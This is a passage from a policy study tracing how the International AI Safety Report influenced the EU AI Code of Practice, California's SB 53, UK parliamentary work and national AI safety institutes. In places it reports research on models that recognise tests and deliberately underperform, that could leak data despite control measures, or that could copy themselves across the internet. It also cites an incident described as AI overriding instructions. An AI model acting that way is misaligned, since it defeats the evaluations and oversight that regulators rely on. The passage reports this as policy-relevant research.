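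| Manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation | Large-scale, harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation | Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion | Manipulation of public opinion |
| Discrimination | Large-scale discrimination | Large-scale, illegal discrimination | Not on the required list | Bias and underrepresentation | Bias |
| Sexual images made with AI | Open question | Additional risk to consider | Not on the required list | Part of harm from fake content | Part of harm from fake content |
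| Job losses | No entry | No entry | Not on the required list | Labour market risks | Labour market risks |

The lists overlap a good deal, but this is weak evidence of influence because many institutions were worried about the same risks. Six months before the interim edition, the Bletchley Declaration had already warned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI that does not act as humans intend.

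"Cyber offence" and "loss of control" are headings in the interim edition and names of risks in the Code. The first draft of the Code also calls its weapons category "dual-use science risks", the title of the interim edition's chapter on the subject. This is the best textual evidence that someone drafting the Code had the report in mind. However, the UK had already used the phrase in its 2023 discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, and the drafters removed it from the Code after a month.

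Other words in the same entry match the G7 code of October 2023. The G7 was concerned that AI could lower the barriers to "weapons development, design acquisition, or use". The first draft of the Code refers to "weapons development, design, acquisition, and use", and the second draft adds the point about lower barriers. The two codes also give the same examples of offensive cyber capabilities, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A shared sequence of words is less likely to be a coincidence than a shared heading, and the drafters had listed the G7 code among their sources.

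The differences between the Code and the report are also evidence against the report's influence. The Code covers radiological and nuclear weapons, while the report's January 2025 chapter is about biological and chemical attacks. The first draft of the Code listed automated AI research as a separate risk. The report's interim edition had no chapter on it, but the safety policy that Anthropic published in October 2024 included a threshold for it.

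The companies' safety frameworks also match the final list better than the report does. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. These closely match the four risks in the final Code, although "loss of control" is broader than autonomy. A drafter would have had to leave out most of the report's chapters on risk to get the same four from it.

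### The third draft and the January 2025 edition

The first full International AI Safety Report came out on 29 January 2025, between the second and third drafts of the Code. If its new evidence changed the drafters' minds about which risks mattered, the change should appear in the third draft, dated 11 March.

In the biggest change to the list, the drafters moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that every signatory had to assess to an appendix of risks for "potential consideration". The appendix also included child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. In a letter to the Commission, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a group of civil society organisations and academics objected that the draft diverged from an international consensus. They quoted the January edition, which lists these harms and biased outputs among those "already well established".

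The critics had read the report correctly on this point, though they called it by the interim edition's title and said it recommended methods, which it avoids doing. The drafters had weakened the Code's treatment of harms for which the report found solid evidence, but kept loss of control, on which the report's experts disagreed. The drafting process therefore seems not to have followed the strength of the evidence.

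But the drafters gave legal reasons, which evidence about harm could not have answered. They argued that these risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws" (quoted in CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark*, 2025). The Act also defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. On a narrow reading, a harm that much weaker models can already cause doesn't qualify, however well researchers have documented it.

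CDT and the other signatories of the letter called this reading flawed. They cited Recitals 110 and 111 in the Act's explanatory preamble, among other provisions, and argued that a model could also pose systemic risk because its impact was equivalent to that of the most capable models. Politicians who had negotiated the Act for the European Parliament and the member states made a similar complaint. Both sides could find support in the definition, which mentions high-impact capabilities but also covers negative effects on fundamental rights.

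Others disliked the list for different reasons. In *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, welcomed parts of the third draft but objected to the choice "to enshrine two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk". The drafters kept their four risks in the final text and did not return discrimination to the required list, despite the arguments that had quoted the report.

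### Provisions with a clearer source

Besides the list of risks, several other provisions in the safety chapter resemble parts of the International AI Safety Report. For most of these provisions, the drafts point to a specific source.

The Code includes a rule on monitoring after release, like the hypothetical ministry's. The rule appeared in the first draft, more than a year before the 2026 edition reported that testing had become harder. The European Commission's first draft also quotes recital 114 of the AI Act, which gives "implementing post-market monitoring" as an example of how companies should manage systemic risk. A researcher who saw only the 2026 edition and the final Code might credit the report with a rule that came from the Act.

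**Levels of unacceptable risk.** The first draft told companies to define the severity at which a risk would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". In Seoul, companies had promised to set thresholds for risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". The drafters had named the Seoul commitments as a source, and in the second draft they cited a numbered item from them in a measure on outside input into companies' decisions.

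The chairs also published an explainer with the third draft, citing the safety frameworks of nine companies. As the civil society letter quotes it, they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by adopting a kind of safety framework that "many companies are already using". The quotations come from opponents of the draft, who had a reason to pick the most damaging phrases, but they are the closest thing to direct evidence of influence in this case. They support the influence of the companies' frameworks, not of the report.

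The second draft has signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle, especially where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment of a risk. This resembles the evidence dilemma, but the drafters cited the EU treaty that contains the principle. They also took a position on the dilemma, since precaution favours acting early.

In December 2024 the drafters added that companies should try to use test methods that reduce the risk of a model deliberately underperforming. This was six weeks before the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared. An unpublished draft of that edition could have prompted the addition, as could the research papers it summarised. According to the European Commission's second draft, most changes in this part of the Code were responses to requests for clearer definitions. An interview with the drafters would be more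 useful for this provision than for any other discussed here.

In the first draft, the drafters asked which security standards companies should follow to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The second draft set the standard at level "SL3" of a benchmark from RAND, an American research organisation. The drafters described this level as protection against well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state, and explained that respondents had wanted something more concrete. Measure 7.3 of the final text still refers to RAND's report on securing model weights.

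RAND's work was easy to use because RAND had already turned its analysis into levels that a rule could require. The International AI Safety Report sets no such levels. This difference, like the example of the Brazilian mayors' reminder letters, suggests that a document's form affects how easily officials can act on it, whatever the quality of its science.

The 2024 and 2025 editions also discussed copyright, which has its own chapter in the Code. The drafters based that chapter on Article 53 of the AI Act and a 2019 EU copyright directive. They cited the directive for the central rule that companies must respect a rightsholder's refusal to let them use a work for text and data mining. The drafters would have had to write a copyright chapter even if there had been no assessment, because the Act obliges companies to have a copyright policy.

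### What the consultations changed

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the drafters received 427 submissions before they started, 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. Their notes show that these responses changed the draft's requirements. For example, the first draft called for sufficient testing by independent experts before a company deployed a model. Companies objected that this could become a system of prior approval, while other respondents wanted compulsory outside tests. The drafters then limited the requirement to cases where a company lacked the expertise to assess a risk itself, or couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market.

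The report may have influenced the Code indirectly through those responses. A respondent could have proposed a measure after reading the interim edition, and the drafters could have adopted it without knowing where it came from. This would be close to the interactive process that Weiss described. ALLAI says that its expert, Catelijne Muller, presented its views to the working groups several times. The published notes rarely identify who asked for a change, so readers can't tell from them what those people had read.

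The notes are also limited as evidence, because drafters who want hundreds of participants to accept a text have good reason to credit the participants for its changes. They have less reason to mention a report that one of the chairs wrote, since companies might have objected that he was turning his own conclusions into rules.

### What can be traced to the report

| Part of the Code | Best-documented source | Evidence for the International AI Safety Report |
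|---|---|---|
| Choice of systemic risks | AI Act, G7 code, companies' frameworks | The second draft cites the interim edition as one of four examples |
| Names of the risks | G7 code for much of the wording | Shared headings; "dual-use science risks" in the first draft |
| Levels of unacceptable risk | Seoul commitments, companies' frameworks | None beyond a shared subject |
| Monitoring after release | Recital 114 of the AI Act | None beyond a shared subject |
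| Precaution | EU treaty | Similar idea, but a different conclusion |
| Tests for deliberate underperformance | Unclear | Plausible timing |
| Security of model weights | RAND | None |
| Copyright | AI Act and 2019 directive | None beyond a shared subject |

Only the first two rows contain evidence that the drafters used the report itself, and neither shows that the Code would have been different without it. The report probably helped the drafters defend their choice of risks and may have supplied a few labels, but no commitment in the Code can be traced to one of the report's findings.

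Measure 2.1 of the final text, on identifying systemic risks, also directs companies to scientific advice from the network of safety institutes and the EU's own scientific panel. The EU panel, which is separate from the UN Scientific Panel, can alert the Commission to models that may pose systemic risk.

Enforcement may give the assessments a larger role than drafting did. In the final chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety and Security* (2025), signatories accept that they will often have to use at least "the state of the art", unless they can conclusively rule out a systemic risk with less advanced methods. The second draft counted tests as state of the art if most AI safety researchers would accept them as among the best. The assessments review what researchers agree on, so they would be natural evidence of whether a test meets such a standard.

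If a company relied entirely on pre-release tests of a model, an official could cite the 2026 edition's finding that models more often distinguish tests from real use, and ask for further evidence. If the company changed its methods as a result, this would be instrumental use, and the correspondence would record it. However, such correspondence is usually confidential, and the Commission's powers were only two months old at the start of October 2026.

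## Citations in national laws, strategies and parliaments

The best-documented case of lawmakers using the International AI Safety Report comes from California. In June 2025, a report by experts advising the governor quoted the January 2025 edition to explain why California needed more information from AI companies. A legislative committee quoted the same passage a month later. In September the governor signed SB 53, which makes the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. But the SB 53 provisions that can be traced most clearly come from chapters of the experts' report that don't cite the International AI Safety Report.

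Other governments' use of the assessment is harder to establish. When the British prime minister warned Parliament about AI in November 2026, he read from a letter by his government's own safety institute. An Australian government page describes the 2026 edition but doesn't connect it to any particular policy.

### A veto and a demand for evidence

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to write safety protocols, undergo outside audits and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe but rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".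 He then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to lead a working group on the subject.

The first full edition of the assessment came out four months after the veto, so it can't have prompted Newsom's demand for evidence. The interim edition was already public, but strong objections from industry gave him reason enough to ask for better evidence without it.

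In their analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, the committee's staff described Newsom as stressing "the importance of addressing the evidence dilemma", although he doesn't use that term in the passage they quote. The staff were applying an idea from the assessment to a decision that predated it. This is a small example of conceptual use, but it is not evidence of what Newsom had read.

### What the working group took from the assessment

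The working group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June. The report says it "build[s] directly upon" the assessment. It uses the assessment's definition of artificial general intelligence and draws on the assessment for much of its summary of what AI models can do and what harm they might cause. For example, it repeats that there is clear evidence of AI-enabled scams and privacy violations, while the evidence on biological attacks and loss of control is growing but still unclear.

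Most of this is background. More importantly, the group quotes the passage on the evidence dilemma at length, then writes that these gaps "motivate our exploration of evidence-generating mechanisms". These mechanisms are public disclosure by AI companies, access to models for outside researchers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. The group therefore used a finding from the assessment as a reason for a type of policy, which is the second step on the four-step scale.

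In the passage the working group quotes, Bengio and his co-authors describe the dangers of acting too early and too late. The group added its own proposal that the state could require companies to release information now, so that later decisions would rest on better evidence. This gave legislators a way to act without first settling how dangerous AI is.

The group would probably have recommended much the same without the assessment. The three chapters that contain its recommendations don't cite the assessment. The chapter on transparency relies heavily on a 2024 index that scored 14 AI developers on how much they disclosed. They averaged 31% for information on how they reduced risks and 15% for information on their models' effects after release. The chapter on incidents builds on a national advisory committee's earlier recommendation, which some members of the group had helped to write.

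Bommasani and colleagues also make a historical case for disclosure that doesn't depend on the International AI Safety Report or its evidence dilemma. Tobacco companies knew from their own research that smoking was harmful but publicly stressed the uncertainty. Energy companies did the same with the findings of their own climate models. They don't accuse AI companies of similar deceit, but they argue that governments need independent checks when an industry knows more about its products' risks than anyone else.

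Like Bengio's team, the working group declined to support or oppose any particular bill. But its principles were specific enough for legislators to use in drafting laws, such as making incident reports compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. It acted much like the boundary organisations in Nebraska and the Pacific, which turned general science into answers to local questions. Several people worked on both reports, so the assessment's ideas could also have reached California through them.

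### From the working group's report to SB 53

Wiener's new bill, SB 53, was much narrower than the one Newsom had vetoed. The committee's staff wrote in July that SB 53 "seeks to implement the recommendations of the Working Group Report", and two passages in the 8 July version of the bill support that description.

The first concerns outside tests of a model before its release. The working group wanted the public to know how much time and access the testers had, whether they were independent, and whether the company limited what they could disclose. The July version required companies to publish the same information, listed in the same order.

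The second concerns how to decide which companies the law covers. The group advised policymakers to consider how early a company can know that it is covered, how easy the relevant quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can check the result. Under the July version, the state's attorney general had to weigh the same three factors, again in the same order, when updating the definition of a large developer. Two matches this close are unlikely to be coincidence, especially three weeks after the final report. However, the working group doesn't cite the assessment in either passage the bill follows.

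Legislators then weakened several provisions, partly to meet objections. *SB 53* (2025), prepared by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September, lists the changes.

| What the working group favoured | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety and security practices | Large developers publish a safety protocol and a report on each new model | Kept in simpler form, with lighter duties for developers with revenue of $500 million a year or less |
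| Disclosure of how outsiders tested a model | Time and extent of access, independence, limits on disclosure | Extent to which outsiders took part |
| More assessment by independent outsiders | Committee adds annual audits from 2030 | Audits removed |
| Protection for whistleblowers, perhaps including contractors | Employees and contractors | Only employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Incident reports, compulsory for developers and open to users | Developers report within 15 days; the public may also report | The same, with a 24-hour limit if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
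| Thresholds that can change with the technology | Attorney general may redefine a large developer | Department of Technology advises the legislature |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the attorney general lost the power to change the definitions. The September summary of the bill includes no legal protection for independent researchers who test models, which the working group had supported, and no duty to disclose how people use a model after its release.

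The revenue threshold shows how legislators can credit experts with more than they recommended. In July the committee's staff described a set of amendments, including a revenue threshold of $100 million, as "additional recommendations from the Working Group Report". But the group had warned that thresholds based on a company's size were generally undesirable, because small firms can build influential and risky models. It accepted that a revenue threshold might suit a law meant to spare start-ups, which was the committee's aim. The amendment was therefore compatible with the report, but the report did not clearly recommend it.

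### How much of SB 53 came from the assessment

The staff quoted the evidence dilemma on the first page of their July analysis, in reply to critics who thought there was too little evidence to justify regulation. The opening summary of the September analysis still describes the working group but omits the quotation. By then, supporters could rely on a report that the governor had commissioned.

The law's text, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, also includes a finding on the law's scientific basis. The finding names the California report and testimony from hearings as evidence of "advances in AI model capabilities" that could pose catastrophic risks. It doesn't mention the International AI Safety Report.

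The California report's section on recent advances relies mostly on what companies had published about their own models, so the science the law appeals to also comes largely from AI companies. OpenAI, for instance, expected that its models would soon be able to help novices create known biological threats, and Google reported that a model had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. In this section, the group cites the assessment only on how models had improved by using more computing power while answering.

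The main duties in SB 53 also have older sources. SB 1047 had already included safety protocols in 2024, before the first full edition of the assessment. A press release from Wiener's office describes SB 53 as putting companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. The promise companies made in Seoul to publish safety frameworks is an obvious precedent.

The votes also make it unlikely that the quotation persuaded the legislature. The Senate had passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 before the July hearing, and the Assembly's privacy committee later approved it by 10 to 0. Newsom was most likely to stop the bill, since he had vetoed its predecessor. He may have found it easier to sign a bill that followed advice he had asked for. If so, the working group had a large influence on the outcome, and the assessment contributed to the extent that it made the group's advice more persuasive.

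An assessment influences policy through an intermediary only if it changes what the intermediary does and that in turn changes the policy. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone is 90% sure that the working group caused the transparency rules, but sees only a 20% chance that the group would have advised something different without the assessment. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that the assessment made the difference is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. Strong evidence that the group influenced the rules therefore does little to make up for weak evidence that the assessment influenced the group.

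### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have much in common with SB 53. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that six state bills, the EU Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic all include the same four measures for developers: assessing the risks of their models, taking steps to reduce them, writing a safety framework and publishing it.

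This similarity is poor evidence that the International AI Safety Report influenced the states, because the four measures were already in the Seoul commitments of May 2024. CSIS attributes the convergence to a "complex coevolution between governments and companies", in which modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law while stricter ones failed. Many states also based their thresholds for computing power on an executive order President Biden issued in 2023.

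California's working group and lawmakers in other states may have influenced each other. The New York Senate passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the month the group finished its report, though a draft of the report had been public since March. In the report, Bommasani and colleagues mention bills in New York and Illinois that would require companies to publish safety protocols and undergo annual audits.

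The states differ most over outside audits. New York's legislators first included compulsory third-party evaluations, then removed them after fierce opposition. California added audits in July and dropped them by September, while Illinois made them compulsory. Legislators in all three states could read the same assessment, so it can't explain their different decisions. Differences in lobbying and in the strength of each bill's supporters are more likely explanations.

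The Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan opens by attacking "red tape and onerous regulation", but it also calls for research on controlling AI, better methods of evaluating it, and government testing for national security risks. The International AI Safety Report covers these subjects at length. However, according to CSIS, the measures continue earlier American policy, so officials did not necessarily take them from the report.

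The administration became more interested in safety in April 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House considered having the government review the most capable models before their release, but in June it chose a voluntary scheme. CSIS attributes the administration's increased interest to Mythos. The second full edition of the assessment had come out only two months before the model, but the administration had declined to back it. Officials may still have read it, but Mythos, whose abilities they could examine for themselves, is the better-supported explanation.

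### Britain's Parliament

Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report and houses its secretariat, but it has no law on the most advanced AI models. In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a speaker complained that the government had promised binding rules for such models and then stalled. Until there is a bill, researchers have to look for the report's influence in debates, committee reports and ministers' statements.

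Two parliamentary committees called for legislation later in the year. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for an AI bill and a dedicated regulator. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, a summary by lawyers, reports that witnesses warned the committee about language models whose behaviour nobody can fully understand or predict. The committee also cited a security incident at OpenAI in July 2026 as evidence that AI systems can ignore or override instructions. The assessments discuss the same dangers, but the committee could have learned about them from its witnesses or the news.

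In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth*, which recommends an AI Safety and Security Bill. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists ten weaknesses that MPs found in British safeguards, including a lack of independent checks on developers' safety claims. The committee used OECD estimates to calculate that AI could add up to £400 billion to the British economy over ten years. It also took evidence from AI developers and from former employees, who described commercial pressures and contracts that discouraged staff from raising concerns.

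Parliamentary committees prefer evidence of this kind because they work by questioning people. MPs can ask a developer why it judges its own models by a different standard from its competitors, and ask again if the answer is vague. A scientist who testifies may well have learned something from the International AI Safety Report, but the committee will usually cite the scientist. Even if the committee cited the assessment itself, its report would reach only the first step of the scale.

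The proposed British system would also rely on national advice. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the AI Security Institute would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the rules.

Andy Burnham, the prime minister, also used national evidence when he first appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other parliamentary committees. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*, he read out parts of a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him that weekend. The institute stressed its uncertainty but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He also told MPs that attackers had used AI tools in a major cyberattack on the government department that pays benefits.

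The letter had several advantages over an international assessment. It was a few days old, whereas the latest full edition of the International AI Safety Report had come out nine months earlier. It also came from Burnham's own government and could address the decision he faced. The institute may also have drawn on the Report, whose secretariat it hosts, when writing the letter, but Burnham's use of the letter shows only that he relied on the institute.

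### Australia's page on the 2026 edition

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a short summary of the second full edition, *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). The department describes growing evidence of real-world harm and notes that AI progress could slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically between now and 2030. It concludes that this uncertainty "highlights a further need" for developers, researchers and policymakers to manage risks properly.

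The assessment makes no recommendations, so this mild conclusion is the department's own. It might narrowly count as arguing from a finding, but the department doesn't say who should do what, and almost any AI policy would be consistent with its advice.

### Placing the citations on the scale

Few of these documents cite the assessment in a way a researcher can evaluate, and most of the citations are in the early steps. In the table, a provision doesn't count as traceable if it has a better-documented source, even if it could match a finding.

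| Date | Document | What it cites and why | Named | Argued from | Operative text | Traceable to the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | California working group's report | January 2025 edition, to summarise the science and justify gathering more evidence | Yes | Yes | None; the report is advisory | The argument is; the detailed recommendations aren't |
| July 2025 | Committee analysis of SB 53 | The evidence dilemma, to answer critics of regulation | Yes | Yes | None; the analysis is advisory | The argument is |
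| September 2025 | SB 53 | The California report, as evidence of advances in AI | Not in the finding that credits its sources | Only through the California report | Disclosure and incident reporting fit the working group's argument | No; the California report is the better-documented source |
| February 2025, updated June 2026 | Australian government page | 2026 edition, to inform readers | Yes | Loosely | None | No |

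A database count of citations would misrepresent even this small group. The California working group refers to the assessment about ten times by a shortened form of *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the title of the interim edition, and only once in the main text as the "International AI Safety Report". Yet it describes a report by 96 experts, which fits the January 2025 edition rather than the smaller interim one. A search by title could miss most of these references or count them towards the wrong edition.

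Duplicates are another problem. A bill analysis from the California Legislature contains the same quotation, with the same introduction, as the committee's July analysis. It may be another copy of that analysis, but a database could count it as a second document citing the assessment.

Publication dates can also be misleading. The Australian page is dated 3 February 2025, a year before the edition it describes came out. The department probably reused its page for the previous edition. Software that relied on the page's date would record a citation to a report that had not yet been published.

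More seriously, a count gives every document the same weight. The Australian page and the working group's report would each count as one citation, although legislators used the report to write SB 53. The law itself might not count at all. Murat and colleagues found that legal documents seldom cite research, so a count may be most likely to miss the policies that matter most.

### Whether taking part leads to citing

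If governments use an assessment more when they help to produce it, those with a nominee on the advisory panel should cite it more often than similar governments without one. Knowing what share of the citing governments had a nominee isn't enough to test this, because countries interested in AI safety are likely both to nominate someone and to write AI policies.

Suppose 20 governments publish policies on advanced AI and 18 of them have a nominee on the panel. Even if having a nominee makes no difference to whether a government cites the assessment, about nine in ten of the governments that cite it will have one. A useful study would compare how often governments with and without nominees cite the assessment, and would need enough governments without nominees to make that comparison.

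California doesn't fit the idea neatly, because a US state has no nominee of its own. Its link to the assessment came through researchers, some of whom had worked on both reports. Working with the writers may matter more than having an official on the panel, but one state is too little evidence to say so confidently.

Near the top of its page on the assessment, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources names Liming Zhu of the national science agency as the country's panel member and lists four Australian organisations that contributed. This gave the department something to publicise at home, but it doesn't show whether taking part also made officials more likely to act on the findings.

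The United States had a Commerce Department official on the panel in 2024 but declined to back the 2026 edition, so its citations could be compared over time. If involvement encourages use, federal documents should cite the assessment less after the country withdrew its support. But the change of administration in January 2025 affected nearly everything else in American AI policy, so a fall in citations would be hard to attribute to that withdrawal.

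Documents from Brazil, Canada, China, India, Japan and South Korea would be a fairer test than a few cases from English-speaking countries. Researchers would have to search them in their original languages, and Overton would be of limited use for some of them. India is particularly useful to check, because any AI strategy it has published since February 2026 should show whether the government used the assessment as its technology minister hoped.

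## Use by AI safety institutes

Assessments should influence AI safety institutes more easily than most other bodies, because institute staff can follow a technical chapter without help and a research director can start a project or change a test without new legislation. The clearest example of this influence is from April 2025, when institute staff and other researchers met in Singapore and drew up a list of research priorities that explicitly builds on the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. But Britain's AI Security Institute, which hosts part of the report's secretariat, doesn't mention the report in its research agenda, and it had started some of the relevant work before the first edition came out.

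*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the first three institutes, in the UK, the US and Japan, as technical government bodies with no regulatory powers. They mainly evaluate models, testing what a model can do and how it behaves. Designing a test is the kind of narrow, low-level decision that Weiss thought research could affect directly.

The same expertise also makes the report less necessary. A ministry official may first learn from an assessment that models can recognise when they are being tested, but a researcher who runs such tests has probably read the original paper and may have written it. For institutes, the report's main value is more likely to be its authority and a common account of the problems that several governments can work from.

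### The secretariat

The International AI Safety Report 2026 lists a secretariat of nine people at the AI Security Institute and five at Mila, the Quebec research institute to which Yoshua Bengio belongs. The British government's web page on the January 2025 edition, which Bengio chaired, describes the secretariat's job as "operational support". The writers control the content, but the British state holds the copyright, and questions about the report go to a British government address.

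The AI Security Institute has treated the report as partly its own work. In May 2024 the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, presented the interim edition as one of its "products", alongside Inspect, its software for testing models.

The report's influence on the British institute is especially hard to date, because the institute's staff work with the report's writers before each edition. The staff can also tell the writers about the institute's concerns.

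### The British agenda and the gaps in the evidence

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, public by May 2025, covers three of the gaps the assessments describe: whether tests measure what matters, whether safeguards hold up against determined users, and whether people could keep control of more capable systems.

One team checks the institute's own testing methods and builds statistical tools for cases with little data. Another attacks models' safeguards. It found that leading models were "surprisingly compliant" with malicious requests when acting as agents, even without jailbreaks. A third has built 50 tasks that test skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet.

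The work on control shows how closely these gaps are connected. The institute sketched the argument that a company would have to make before it could safely use an AI agent internally without the agent leaking secret data. The argument rests on three claims:

1. The testers drew out the model's full ability to leak data.
2. The control measures work at least as well in real use as they did in testing.
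3. The company was cautious when it predicted the risk in real use from the test results.

A model that can tell when it is being tested might hide its abilities, which would undermine the first claim, or behave better than it would in real use, which would undermine the second. The 2026 edition's finding about unreliable tests therefore applies directly to the institute's work.

But the institute gives its own reasons for studying these subjects. It favours studying risks that could cause severe harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced AI makes worse, and solutions that a government body is well placed to deliver. It has also adjusted its programme to "government and international priorities". That phrase could refer to the report, but it could equally refer to what a minister wants.

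The institute's funding calls don't rely on the report either. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page describes the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. In Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, justified the fund by pointing to "key open questions in technical AI safety", namely alignment and human oversight. For a separate programme on AI systems that might act against people's intentions, the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* refers applicants who want more ideas to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Applicants need specific problems to work on, so such lists are more useful to them than a review of what is known.

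The institute hosts the report's secretariat, so it can't have overlooked the report. It may have seen little point in citing it, since a funder gains no independent support from a document it helped to produce. Outsiders have more reason to cite the report, and techUK (2025), a trade body, did so in May 2025 when it explained why the institute works on keeping AI under human control. Someone searching carelessly could count that as a citation by the institute.

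### Which came first

Dates can rule out some claims of influence, even though British staff saw drafts.

| Topic | British institute | International AI Safety Report | What the order suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | Begun by February 2024 | Interim edition, May 2024 | The institute didn't get the idea from the report |
| Resilience of society to AI failures and misuse | Grants announced at the Seoul summit, May 2024; new research activity in 2025 | Own section in the February 2026 edition | The institute's work preceded that section |
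| Models that recognise tests and underperform | Further tests planned by May 2025 | The February 2026 edition finds that recognising tests has become more common | The 2026 finding didn't prompt the plan, but an earlier edition might have |
| Safeguards and human oversight | Challenge Fund, March 2025 | First full edition, January 2025 | Influence is possible, but the institute gave other reasons |

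The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* had already included public evaluations of AI in the institute's mission in November 2023. Testing had begun by the time of the AI Security Institute's *Third progress report* in February 2024, when only the principles behind the international scientific assessment were public.

The Challenge Fund, in the last row, opened five weeks after the January 2025 edition came out. The institute had known beforehand what the long report would contain, so it did not have to read it and design a grant programme in only those five weeks.

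The institute may also have influenced the 2026 edition. Its agenda lists six areas of risk: cyberattacks, dual-use science, crime, autonomous systems, the resilience of society, and influence over people. The 2026 edition has chapters on close equivalents of all six, although it treats resilience as a form of risk management. Its narrower scope also leaves out bias. The institute had put "security" in its name in February 2025, as planning for the 2026 edition began, and observers read the change as a move away from subjects such as bias.

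Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report's scope after an extensive consultation, and most of the risks that the report and the institute share go back to Bletchley. The overlap therefore doesn't show that the secretariat pressed for the host's priorities. Because of the overlap, though, a later match between the report and the institute's work shouldn't automatically be attributed to the report's influence.

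### Institutes in other countries

Most other institutes have weaker links with the report, so their use of it would be easier to interpret.

| Country | Institute began | Documented link with the report or the Singapore priorities |
|---|---|---|
| United States | November 2023 | Its parent agency's guidelines on misuse were a source for the 2025 priorities |
| Japan | February 2024 | Staff contributed to the 2025 and 2026 priorities |
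| Singapore | May 2024, from an existing research centre | An institute representative contributed in 2025 |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Staff contributed in 2025 and 2026 |
| Canada | November 2024 | None for the institute itself, though Mila shares the secretariat |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Sits in the department that publishes Australia's page on the report |

The American and Japanese institutes existed before the interim edition, so the report can't be why those governments set them up. The Australian institute came later, but Australia had joined the international network of institutes a year earlier, which gave it a reason to create one whatever the report found.

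The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and gave it a mission focused on innovation and national security. The administration renamed it again in October 2026, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The center still tests models, which shows that a government can want evaluations without backing the report.

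Joint tests in Asia have focused on a different problem, data leakage. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a web page with the same title as the 2026 research priorities, describes a joint evaluation with South Korea of whether AI agents could complete routine work without leaking data. The institute also held a contest in which participants from 14 countries tried to make AI applications leak data in English and regional languages. They found that protection was inadequate in several languages.

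These exercises fit the report's general concern with safeguards, but the choice of languages is more simply explained by Singaporean officials' need to know whether safeguards work in the languages people in the region speak. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the tests are salient because they answer a local question, which officials could ask without an international assessment.

### The network and its new name

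The international network of institutes, which leaders proposed at Seoul, began work in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The network changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, give more weight to the removal of "safety". The new name probably made it easier for the US to stay, since it had already removed "safety" from its own institute's name.

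The narrower purpose does match one of the report's main gaps. After members met in San Diego, the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported their agreement that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, report how uncertain the result is, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and consider different languages and cultures. Members hadn't settled how to test a whole AI system, as opposed to the model inside it, or whether every test should start from a theory of how harm would occur.

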